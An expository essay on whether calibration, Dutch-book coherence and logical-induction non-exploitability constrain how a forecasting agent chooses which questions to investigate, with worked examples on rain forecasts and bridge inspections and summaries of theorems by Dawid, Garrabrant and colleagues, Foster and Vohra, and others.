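# Calibration and non-exploitability when an agent chooses its own questions

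## What are calibration and non-exploitability, and what is a choice of questions?

Calibration and non-exploitability are standards for judging the probabilities that an agent (a person, an institution or a computer program) attaches to claims. An agent is well calibrated if the claims it calls 70 percent likely turn out true about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. It is non-exploitable if no opponent of a certain kind can keep making money forever by betting against it at its own odds. Both standards apply to the agent's answers, but an agent with limited time also has to choose which questions to look into. Even if its answers are excellent, it may have chosen poor questions, or ones that others can't safely generalise from.

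### Credence and calibration

Epistemologists call the probability an agent assigns to a claim the agent's *credence* in that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces the idea by noting that people believe some things more strongly than others. Someone who is 80 percent confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it.

*Calibration* compares credences with what happens. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast rain for the same hundred days, 36 of which are wet, and both use only four numbers.

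| Stated chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Ana: wet days among them | Ben: wet days among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| 30% | 30 | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) |
| 70% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| 90% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 6 (60%) |

Ana is perfectly calibrated. Ben is overconfident at both ends: rain came on only six of the ten days when he was nearly sure of it, and twice as often as he expected on the days when he nearly ruled it out. (Real records are never as neat as Ana's. With only ten days in the bottom row, eight wet ones would be no embarrassment to her.)

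Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defines calibration over a long run of forecasts, in principle an infinite one. For each value ω, p is the proportion of days on which it rained, among those when the forecast chance of rain was close to ω. The forecaster is well calibrated if p = ω for every ω. This definition uses neither a "true" chance of rain on a given day nor repeated trials under constant conditions. The days grouped under one value of ω may have nothing in common except their forecast, so the definition extends easily to one-off claims, including mathematical ones.

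Experienced weather forecasters are fairly well calibrated, according to the studies Dawid cites. But suppose a third forecaster, Carla, knows only that 36 percent of days are wet and says "36 percent" every morning. She is as well calibrated as Ana, even though her forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain, and adds that people have often treated calibration as a minimum standard for a good forecaster.

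### Bets and sure losses

Betting gives a different test, which can reveal a fault in a set of credences before any outcome is known. The test treats each credence as a price. If Ana's credence in a claim is 0.75, then by her own estimate $75 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation. The agent will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one of them will pay out, so the agent loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets a *Dutch book* if the agent finds each bet acceptable on its own but the bets together guarantee a loss.

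The trouble arises because 0.75 and 0.30 add up to more than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that whenever an agent's betting odds break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse theorem that if the odds obey the axioms, then with suitable limits on the bets allowed, no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Credences that obey the axioms are called *coherent*. The conclusion of the Dutch book argument is that a rational agent's credences should be coherent.

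Critics have found many gaps between the theorem and that conclusion. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookie clever enough to take its money. If the bookie took the other side of each bet, the same incoherence would guarantee the agent a gain. So the argument is weak as a prediction that incoherent people will go broke. It works better as a diagnosis, because the two tickets reveal a conflict already present in the agent's opinions, and the dollars are a way of measuring it.

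### A weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power

The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent agent must be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rest of mathematics, and the agent must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must give the claim that it is a probability of 0. A person who has not computed the digit and says "10 percent" sounds reasonable, but by the classical standard they are open to a sure loss against a bookie who has computed it.

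The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967. Someone who had to bet money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The philosopher Hacking took up the problem the same year and called it entirely general. He was among those who wanted a weaker Dutch book standard that a limited reasoner could meet.

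Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, supplied one. Their standard keeps the bets and limits the bookies. It has several working parts.

The first is a market in which each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's credence, so a price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50 percent that day.

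A *deductive process* determines when shares pay by settling logical claims over time. Formally, it is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ holds what the process has established by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the reasoner's task as anticipating what this rote search will find, well before the search finds it.

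The opponents are *traders*, which are computable strategies that place orders based on the prices up to and including today's. A trader might buy three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sell two shares of another at 30 cents, for a net outlay of 60 cents. Only traders that run in polynomial time count, meaning that the time they take to compute their orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This rules out exponentially long searches. Polynomial time was chosen partly for convenience, and a stricter limit would give a less demanding standard.

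A trader's orders must also vary continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents by buying at any price under 50 cents and selling at any other. No price would be safe for the reasoner. If the trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, at some price in between it does neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their definition of when a trader has beaten the market with the example of a reasoner that keeps the price of "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process first outputs "1+1=2" on day 11. By the end of day 10, the trader has spent $5 on ten shares. Nothing proved so far rules out that those shares are worthless, so the trader could lose all $5, but that is the most it ever stands to lose. From day 11 on, every share is worth a dollar and still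 costs 50 cents. The trader is $5.50 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000, and its gain grows without limit.

That pattern is *exploitation*. On each day n, the trader's cash and shares have a value under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is *non-exploitable* by a class of traders if none of them can exploit its prices, and a *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

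Valuing the shares under every assignment still in play lets a trader profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, $5 in all, and the deductive process later proves that at least one of the two is true. The holding is now worth at least $10, even if no proof ever shows which one.

The standard is looser than the old one in two ways. The reasoner need not know the result of a computation that is too long for any polynomial-time trader, because no such trader could profit from its ignorance. The reasoner may also make mistakes, even large ones, as long as it doesn't keep losing money on them. If it had raised the price of "1+1=2" to a dollar after day 1,000 and kept it there, the trader's winnings would have stopped at $500, which would not count as exploitation. This looseness makes the standard achievable.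 Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable logical inductor for every deductive process, and they derive a form of calibration from the same criterion. The looseness also means that the standard concerns the long run, with no useful bound on how long one must wait, and they describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Four acts, and the rule for one of them

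Calibration, coherence and non-exploitability are *belief-quality criteria*, which means they are used to judge credences. Having a credence is only one of the things an agent does with a question, and it is easily confused with the others.

A county engineer looks after 500 bridges, 400 recent and 100 old. Before leaving the office, she gives each recent bridge a 90 percent chance of being sound and each old one 40 percent. When she gives a bridge a probability in this way, she is *having a credence* about whether it is sound. This takes almost no effort, and she can do it for bridges she will never visit. She can also decline to do it. Some philosophers, including Bruno de Finetti, have held that coherence constrains how an agent's credences fit together but leaves the agent free to have no credence about a given claim.

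Inspecting a bridge is *settling* the claim. It takes the engineer a day, which she then can't spend on other bridges. In mathematics, settling a claim means searching for a proof or running a program to the end. Telling the county what she found is *reporting*, and she could do it badly even after faultless inspections, for instance by publishing only the failures. Someone, perhaps the engineer or a newspaper, will then say something about the county's bridges in general, which is *drawing a conclusion* from many answers.

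Suppose her credences are exactly calibrated, so that 40 of the recent bridges and 60 of the old ones are unsound. She inspects 50 old bridges, finds 30 unsound and reports all 50 results. A reader who concludes that 60 percent of the county's bridges are unsound is wrong, since the true figure is 20 percent. The engineer's credences were good and her report was complete, but the reader treated 50 old bridges as a sample of all 500. Someone who knew how she had picked them could have avoided that mistake.

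An agent's *question policy* is the rule it uses to choose which claim to investigate next, given what it knows so far, including earlier answers and its current credences. An engineer inspecting bridges might start with the oldest, the one that costs least to inspect, the one she is least sure about, or the one most likely to prove her right. Two engineers could agree on the probability that each bridge is sound and still spend the year inspecting entirely different bridges, because they follow different question policies.

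Ana's questions followed the calendar, since each day's question was whether it would rain the next day. A logical inductor has a price for every sentence, but its definition takes as given the deductive process, and therefore the order in which claims get settled. The definition leaves out a question policy, which Savage's complaint about the digit of π already involved, since such a policy covers whether a digit is worth computing. Garrabrant and colleagues trace back to Savage the wish for a reasoner that can focus on the claims that matter for a decision, and they acknowledge that theirs does not "think about what to think about".

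A poor policy for choosing questions may distort an agent's beliefs as well as waste its effort. Work on mathematical uncertainty in 2016 showed that a person can push some idealised reasoners' confidence in an unsettled claim up or down by presenting them with only valid proofs in a carefully chosen order. A reasoner that picks its own proofs might mislead itself in the same way. Does it need principles for choosing which proofs to examine in order to avoid this?

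## Why does good calibration leave the choice of questions free?

Calibration does not constrain an agent's question policy because, by its own reckoning, a well-calibrated agent will look calibrated under any policy in which it picks each question before seeing the answer. This follows from a theorem Dawid proved in 1982 about which days one may use to check a weather forecaster.

### A theorem for every admissible selection

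Each day the forecaster gives a probability for some event of the following day, such as rain. The theorem uses this notation:

- Bᵢ is everything the forecaster knows on day i. It only ever grows, because he forgets nothing.
- Π is his probability distribution over everything that might happen.
- Sᵢ is the event he forecasts for day i, and Yᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- Ỹᵢ = Π(Sᵢ | Bᵢ₋₁) is his forecast, the probability he gives Sᵢ the day before.
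- ξᵢ is 1 if day i goes into a test set and 0 if it stays out.

Any rule can be used to choose the test set, and the rule can change with experience, as long as the decision about day i uses only the information in Bᵢ₋₁. Dawid calls such a selection *admissible*. "Every Sunday", "every day after a wet day" and "every day with a forecast between 65 and 75 percent" are all admissible, but "every day on which it rained" is not.

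After k days, the test set has νₖ days in it. The event happened on a proportion pₖ of them, and the average forecast for them was πₖ:

νₖ = ξ₁ + … + ξₖ

pₖ = (ξ₁Y₁ + … + ξₖYₖ) / νₖ

πₖ = (ξ₁Ỹ₁ + … + ξₖỸₖ) / νₖ

**Theorem.** If the selection is admissible then, with Π-probability one, pₖ − πₖ → 0 whenever νₖ → ∞.

Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the test set contains the days with a forecast close to some value ω.

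The proof works because a fair bet stays fair if you decide whether to take it before you know the outcome. The forecaster's surprise on day i is Yᵢ − Ỹᵢ. After a 70 percent forecast of rain, the surprise is +0.3 if the day is wet and −0.7 if it is dry. Under his own probabilities the expected surprise is zero, because 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. It is still zero on the days that an admissible rule selects, since the rule selects each day before the outcome is known.

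We can form a running total by dividing the surprise on the nth selected day by n before adding it. The expected change in this total is always zero, so the total is a *martingale*. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the nth selected day adds at most 1/(4n²) to the variance of the total. These additions sum to less than 0.42, however long the run. Because its variance is bounded, the total converges to a finite limit with probability one. By Kronecker's lemma, if a series a₁/1 + a₂/2 + … converges, then the average of the a's goes to zero. Here the a's are the surprises on selected days, and their average is pₖ − πₖ.

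The selection rule must not use a day's outcome to decide whether to include that day. A rule that selects only dry days makes pₖ equal to 0 whatever the forecasts were, so even the best forecaster would fail the test.

The "probability one" in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so a coherent forecaster is certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, but he may be wrong. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but Kadane would expect something they had thought impossible to happen before many days had passed.

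Dawid found the certainty disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a median temperature for each day, and over many years 80 percent of the readings come out above it. If he is coherent, he gives each reading an even chance of exceeding its median regardless of earlier readings, so he has to attribute the whole record to bad luck. Realistic forecasters don't trust themselves that much, and the result made Dawid less confident that coherence is the right standard everywhere. Kadane was less troubled because nobody could write down a full Π in practice.

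### When the forecaster picks the events

So far the events have come from outside, one per day, and the only choice has been which days to check. An agent that chooses its own questions decides what Sᵢ is.

Dawid's theorem also covers events that the forecaster constructs himself. In Dawid's example, a forecaster works out each day a range that he is 75 percent sure will contain tomorrow's maximum temperature in Denver. The day's event is that the temperature falls inside the range. This event is different every day, but the same proof applies, so he should expect 75 percent of his ranges to succeed, both overall and on any infinite admissible selection of days. The only extra condition is that by day i it is clear which event was at issue and whether it happened. An agent with limited time can meet this condition even if it never learns the answers to the questions it skips.

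The forecast must still account for how the agent picks the event. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the event is "the coin I pick landed heads". If I pick before looking, the probability is 1/2, the same as my credence in either coin. If I look first and pick a coin that landed heads whenever there is one, the probability is 3/4, and forecasting 1/2 will make me look badly calibrated. Choosing in advance lets an agent use its ordinary credence in a claim as its forecast for "the claim I chose is true".

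A question policy that meets this condition can be as lopsided as the agent likes. The theorem holds for every such policy, so it can't rule any of them out.

### Strength and corrosion

Suppose a new bridge design raises 200 yes-or-no questions, 100 about strength and 100 about corrosion. The true answer favours the design on 90 of the strength questions and 40 of the corrosion questions. An agent's credence in a favourable answer is 0.9 for every strength question and 0.4 for every corrosion question, and nothing it knows helps it tell questions of the same type apart. It has time for 100 questions.

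| What the agent asks | Average credence | Favourable answers (typical) | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strength | 0.90 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 corrosion | 0.40 | 40 | 40% |
| 50 of each | 0.65 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 65% |

The agent is calibrated in every row. In the last row, about 45 of the 50 claims it gave a probability of 0.9 come out favourable, as do about 20 of the 50 it gave 0.4. But a reader who saw only the last column would form a very different opinion of the design from each row. By varying the mix of claims, the agent can produce any share between 40 and 90 percent, and it can roughly predict that share before it asks any questions. The theorem limits the gap between pₖ and πₖ, but the agent can still move both numbers up or down together.

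There are two separate gaps here in what calibration can tell us.

Calibration does not measure how well the agent chooses its questions. An agent whose credences are all exactly right, including the 0.4 on corrosion, can spend all its time on strength and still have a perfect calibration record. Whether that is a bad policy depends on what the answers are for. It is the right policy for someone who only wants to know about strength.

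Calibration also doesn't test credences about questions that nobody settles. Imagine a second agent that gives strength questions 0.9, as before, but is also 90 percent confident of a favourable answer to each corrosion question. If both agents ask only about strength, they will have the same record of 100 forecasts of 0.9, of which 90 came true. No calculation on the two records could reveal that one agent is right about corrosion and the other is far too confident. Asking the overconfident agent whether it trusts itself wouldn't help either. By the theorem, if it is coherent, it is certain that it would be calibrated on a long run of corrosion questions too.

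Either problem can occur without the other. If a client sends the agent only strength questions, the agent has no question policy to criticise, but its credences about corrosion still go untested. If an auditor settled a random sample of corrosion questions and found the 0.4 credences well calibrated, the agent's decision to ask only about strength would still be just as lopsided.

### Calibration without trusting the forecaster's prior

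Dawid's theorem describes only what the forecaster expects, so it might seem too weak to settle the matter. A guarantee that held in fact, and not just in the forecaster's opinion, might limit the choice of questions. Dawid wondered whether any coherent distribution could be calibrated no matter what happened, but doubted it.

No prior is calibrated in every world. In the one-page note *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes imagines that the real chance of rain each day depends on the forecast and never equals it. For example, the chance could be 50 percentage points above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and 100 percent minus the forecast when it is higher. Then it rains on about 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on about 30 percent of those with a 70 percent forecast. One can construct such a world for any prior.

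Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* describes a cruder adversary that also works. It makes it snow on every day when the forecast probability of snow is below one half, and on no other day, so any deterministic method fails on at least one of these two groups of days. Belot also proves that, for any given method, the data sequences on which it fails are typical in a topological sense. The Bayesian forecaster gives those sequences a probability of zero. The two results are consistent because topology and probability measure the size of a set in different ways, but together they make the forecaster's confidence look less like evidence that it is calibrated.

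Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and bridges don't corrode because an engineer was optimistic. But someone who knew the answers and saw the agent's credences could ask about true claims that it doubts and false claims that it believes. The agent would then look as badly calibrated as if outcomes did respond to its credences, even though the answers used to score it were all correct. An admissible selection forbids this kind of peeking at the answers.

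*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the data. Nature can keep a predictable forecaster from being calibrated. The paper shows that a forecaster who may randomise, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between saying 40 percent and 50 percent, can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence of events.

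Foster and Vohra (2011) give a compact proof in their survey *Calibration*. To measure miscalibration, they take the squared difference between each forecast value and the observed frequency on days with that forecast, weight it by the share of those days, and add up the results. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1.

Suppose first that Nature must reveal its strategy, which may involve chance, before play starts. The forecaster can then calculate the real chance of rain each day and quote it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Over a long enough run, the expected score is at most 1/k. The forecaster doesn't actually know Nature's strategy, but the minimax theorem implies that in a finite zero-sum game where both sides may randomise, the expected result is the same whichever side commits first. So the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that does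 equally well without knowing Nature's.

This forecaster needs to know even less about the weather than Carla, who said "36 percent" every morning. A calibrated forecaster can also be less useful than a miscalibrated one. If wet and dry days alternate forever, someone who says "50 percent" every day is perfectly calibrated. Someone who says "90 percent" before each wet day and "10 percent" before each dry one is miscalibrated, but their forecasts distinguish the wet days from the dry ones.

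### Tests with many checking rules

One remedy is to demand calibration on many subsequences at once. A *checking rule* marks certain days based on what has happened so far, and the forecasts have to match the frequencies on the marked days. Foster and Vohra show why a couple of rules aren't enough. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 50 percent passes when checked on all days, on odd days or on even days. It fails a rule that marks the days after two dry ones, because those days are always wet.

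Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, show how to construct, for any countable collection of checking rules, a randomised forecasting scheme that passes them all on every possible data sequence. One such collection contains every rule that a computer program could carry out.

Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, lets the event vary as well. After seeing each day's weather, an inspector decides what to check next, perhaps rain on one day and fog on another, and may draw the whole plan of inspection at random. The forecaster knows the probability of each plan but not which one the inspector drew. Even so, there is a forecasting scheme that passes almost every plan, whatever the weather.

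In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) turn the tests into bets, much like the traders' bets in logical induction. A player called Sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and may bet for or against each day's event at the forecaster's odds, but may never risk going into debt. A stake of M on a day with forecast p changes Sceptic's capital by M(x − p), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Sceptic refutes the forecasts by becoming infinitely rich. Vovk and Shafer prove that if Sceptic must announce each day's betting strategy in advance, a randomising forecaster can almost surely prevent this. Their result covers tests beyond calibration, such as whether the averages converge as fast as probability theory predicts.

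*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008), however, reports in its abstract that no universal randomised algorithm stays calibrated under all the computationally efficient checking rules that use both past outcomes and forecasts. This is probably compatible with the earlier results, because a scheme that passes every computable test need not be computable itself, and Lehrer notes that his is not.

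Passing many tests also takes many rounds. In *online multicalibration*, a version of the problem, the forecaster sees background information (a *context*) before each forecast and must be calibrated within each of many groups of cases. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that over T rounds, the total error in the worst group must in general grow like T^(2/3), which existing methods achieve up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the average error per round is about 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. Three groups are enough to force this rate if membership may depend on the forecast. Ordinary calibration is strictly easier, though nobody yet knows its exact rate.

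### Do the stronger guarantees restrict the questions?

Calibration guarantees don't restrict which questions an agent asks, because they hold for every sequence of outcomes, including any sequence that a question policy produces. If an agent asks only about strength and gets a long run of favourable answers, the guarantees apply to that run as they would to any other.

The forecaster doesn't choose the question in any of these games. Vovk and Shafer's game has no move for choosing one. Sceptic can decline to bet on a day's event but can't replace it with another. In multicalibration, the forecaster is given the context. The guarantees would survive if we added a step in which the forecaster chooses the question, provided it does so before drawing that round's random forecast. Otherwise it could draw 0.9 and then ask about corrosion, or draw 0.4 and ask about strength, and it would be as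 badly off as if Nature had seen the forecast. Like the ban on peeking, this condition restricts when the forecaster chooses but not what it chooses.

The agent's credences on questions it has not asked also stay untested. Lehrer's inspector can switch from rain to fog because everyone learns the full state of the weather each evening, whichever event he checks. An agent that spends a day on each answer learns only what it asked about, and no calibration score includes a corrosion question that is still open.

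A more sophisticated test would only partly help. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni's about tests that end after a finite number of days and rarely fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows nothing can pass any such test with high probability. Some tests escape this result by examining the forecasting method itself, including the forecasts it would have made if events had gone differently. The equivalent for the bridge would be to ask the agent for its credences about corrosion, which it never investigated. That would expose the disagreement between the two agents. But to find out which agent was right, someone would have to settle some corrosion questions, and so would need a question policy of their own.

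In one line of work, the choice of question does affect how good the answers are. *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (Qiao and Valiant, 2019) studies a forecaster who watches n numbers between 0 and 1 arrive one at a time and must at some point predict the average of the next stretch. The forecaster chooses when to predict and how long the stretch is. The numbers may follow any pattern, even one designed to be hard to predict, as long as they don't react to the forecaster.

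In a simple method due to Drucker, the forecaster cuts the sequence into blocks whose length is a randomly chosen power of two, picks one block at random, watches its first half, and predicts that the second half will have the same average. This works because a sequence can't be erratic on every scale at once. If single numbers behave like coin tosses, for example, long averages settle near one half. For a sequence of n numbers, the expected squared error is at most 1/log₂ n, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The bound falls very slowly as n grows. It is 0.05 for about a million numbers, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22, and reaching 0.01 would take 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Even this slow improvement depends on the freedom to choose. If the forecaster must always predict at the same moment, always over the same length, or always through to the end, some sequence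 keeps the expected squared error at 1/64 or more, however large n is.

*Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) studies the intermediate case in which the forecaster may predict only at certain permitted moments. If those moments are evenly spaced, the error still goes to zero as their number grows. If the waits between them keep doubling (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), the error never goes to zero, even with unlimited data, because any stretch the forecaster picks lies largely within a single wait, and an adversary can toss a coin to decide whether to fill each wait with all zeros or all ones. A rule that narrowed the forecaster's choice of questions in this way would make the answers worse.

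## What does logical induction guarantee about the questions an agent picks?

A logical inductor's prices are right on average, in a sense defined below, over many ways of selecting claims, including ways that depend on the prices themselves. But non-exploitability, like calibration, does not favour one policy for choosing questions over another.

### An inductor for every order of settling

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, whose prices have to fit the process already given. The definition requires only that a program can generate the process and that the process never retracts a claim. A process could output theorems in order of length, put off everything about corrosion for a million days, or leave corrosion out permanently. Each of these processes has a logical inductor, so meeting the logical induction criterion is no evidence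 that the agent settled sensible questions.

The proof builds the inductor explicitly. It merges all the polynomial-time traders into one big trader, giving each a budget and a weight that shrinks down the list, and adding more of them each day. On day n the algorithm searches for prices at which the big trader's orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the claims turn out. To show that such prices exist, the proof defines an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the big trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at a full dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't profit. The 2⁻ⁿ allows for rounding. Over all days the big trader gains less than $1, so no single trader can exploit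 the market, because if one could, the big trader could too.

This construction uses the deductive process only to enforce the traders' budgets, not to search for prices. To stop a trader from overspending, the algorithm calculates the most the trader could have lost, given what the process has established so far.

An agent can use its own prices to decide what to settle next. It can look at its prices up to day n−1, choose a claim, settle it, add the answer to Dₙ, and only then compute the prices for day n. The resulting sequence of Dₙ is a computable deductive process, so the theorem covers it.

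### What a trade can pay for

Perhaps a trader could still make an agent pay for ignoring an important question. The definition of a trade rules this out. A trade on day n has the form

T = ξ₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − pₖ)

where each φ is a sentence, p is its price that day, and ξ is the number of shares bought (negative for a sale). Each bracket means "buy one share at today's price". To value the trade under some assignment of true and false, replace each φ with 1 or 0. To value it by the market's own probabilities, replace each φ with its price p. Every bracket is then zero, so every trade has an expected value of exactly zero by the market's own prices. A trader comes out ahead only if the process later reveals that the shares were worth more than it paid, or that those it sold were worth less.

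A share in a corrosion claim therefore pays if the claim is true. No share pays because somebody ought to have checked the claim.

A trader can bet on what the question policy will do. "The process settles corrosion claim 7 by day 1,000" is a statement about a program's behavior, so it has a price like any other sentence. An agent that kept mispricing such claims would lose money, so a logical inductor learns to predict which claims it will leave unsettled. We could also formalize the claim "settling claim 7 by day 1,000 would have led to a better decision", and the inductor would price that too, perhaps at 99 cents. Even if that price were accurate, the agent could go on ignoring claim 7, because the logical induction criterion doesn't require the price to affect what the process does next.

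Garrabrant and colleagues list directing a logical inductor towards a particular question as an open problem. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has no obvious way to steer the algorithm towards it. They speculate that a separate program could direct the computing effort and use a partly trained inductor to identify which other facts are likely to bear on the conjecture. The separate program would then choose the questions.

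### Three guarantees

The guarantees concern the prices of the claims an agent picks. Suppose a polynomial-time program can write out a list of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and the process eventually settles all of them. A claim can be quick to write down even if it is very slow to settle. Let Pᵢ(φᵢ) be the price of the i-th claim on day i, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the claim is provable and 0 if its negation is.

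A *weighting* gives each claim a number wᵢ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 picks the claim, 0 skips it, and a fraction partly picks it. The weighting is *divergent* if the weights add up to infinity, so that the selection never dries up. The bias after n days is

Bₙ = [w₁(P₁(φ₁) − V₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Vₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

which is the average price of the selected claims minus the share of them that are true. Dawid's theorem is about the same gap, with the sign reversed and whole days in place of fractions.

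Under **recurring unbiasedness**, Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often for every divergent weighting generable from the market's prices. If Bₙ converges, it therefore converges to 0.

Recurring calibration applies when a divergent weighting picks out claims priced between a and b. The share of true claims among them then comes arbitrarily close to the interval from a to b infinitely often. If that share converges, its limit lies in the interval.

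**Unbiasedness from feedback.** Suppose a generable divergent weighting picks claims only on days f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < …, where f is reasonably quick to compute. Suppose also that the truth of the claim picked on day f(n) can be computed in time proportional to f(n+1). Then Bₙ converges to 0.

A weighting is *generable* if a polynomial-time program can write down, for each day, a formula that gives that day's weight from the prices up to and including that day. The formula may use addition, multiplication, maximums and a safe form of division, all of which are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a weighting that singles out claims priced above 0.5. It can't switch on abruptly at 0.5, so it phases in over one cent:

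| Price of the claim that day | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.503 | 0.3 |
| 0.506 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 1 |

Used as a question policy, this formula picks only claims that the agent already leans towards believing. The guarantee covers this policy, even though it may seem to invite self-deception. If the share of true claims among those picked and their average price both converge, they converge to the same value. Other formulas pick the claims the agent is least sure about, or those whose price has risen since yesterday.

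A more general version of the theorem covers choices between questions. Suppose the agent compares a strength claim with a corrosion claim each day and picks the one with the higher price, but blends the two if the strength claim leads by less than ten cents. With strength at 62 cents and corrosion at 58, the gap is four cents, so the agent counts the day as 0.4 of the strength claim and 0.6 of the corrosion claim, at a combined price of 59.6 cents. In the long run, the combined prices match the combined truth values in the same sense as before.

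The proof of recurring unbiasedness shows that a trader could profit from a lasting bias. Suppose that from some day on, the selected claims are always underpriced by some fixed margin on average. A trader can buy them in proportion to their weights, in amounts small enough to stay within a fixed budget, and earn a fixed return on its stake once the deductive process settles them. Traders who start later and later can make the same trade, and a logical inductor can't leave such an opportunity open forever. So the underpricing can't last, and neither can overpricing, by the same argument with sales in place of purchases. As the weights add up, each new claim moves the average less and less, so the bias can't keep crossing zero without coming close to it.

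Recurring calibration is the special case of recurring unbiasedness in which the weights depend on a price band. It is weaker than it looks, because a reasoner could repair a poor record at 80 percent by quoting "80 percent" for claims it knows to be true. Recurring unbiasedness is harder to game, because any generable weighting that singles out those claims would show that they were underpriced.

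### When good prices look terrible

The bias only has to return to zero infinitely often, and it can be large nearly all the rest of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sequence they call *clusters*. Its claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in a block are equivalent, each stating that a certain digit of π is even. The position of the digit comes from the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. With the usual definition of that function, and counting digits after the decimal point, the sequence begins like this:

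| Block | Claims | Digit of π | Even? | True claims so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3rd | No (1) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 2 | 10 | 7th | Yes (6) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 3 | 100 | 61st | No (5) | 10 of 111 (9%) |
| 4 | 1,000 | Far out of reach | Unknown | 1,010 of 1,111 (91%) or 10 of 1,111 (1%) |

From the fourth block on, 50 percent is the only sensible price for anyone who can't predict distant digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices approach 50 percent if those digits are unpredictable.

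But if someone says "50 percent" throughout and the fourth digit is even, the running share of true claims is between 45 and 55 percent on only 41 of that block's 1,000 days. If the digit is odd, the share never gets above 9 percent in the block. Each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so if the digits keep changing parity, the share keeps swinging between roughly 0 to 10 percent and 90 to 100 percent. It then passes through 50 percent infinitely often, which is all that recurring calibration requires.

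Late feedback causes the problem. Dawid's forecaster learns whether it rained before making the next forecast, so one wet day in a block like this would reveal the rest. Here the agent has assigned probabilities to all 1,000 claims long before anyone could know the first answer.

Unbiasedness from feedback guarantees that the bias goes to zero if the agent picks each claim only after there has been time to compute the answer to the previous one. But in this sequence the agent would have to wait so long between picks that it would skip almost every block.

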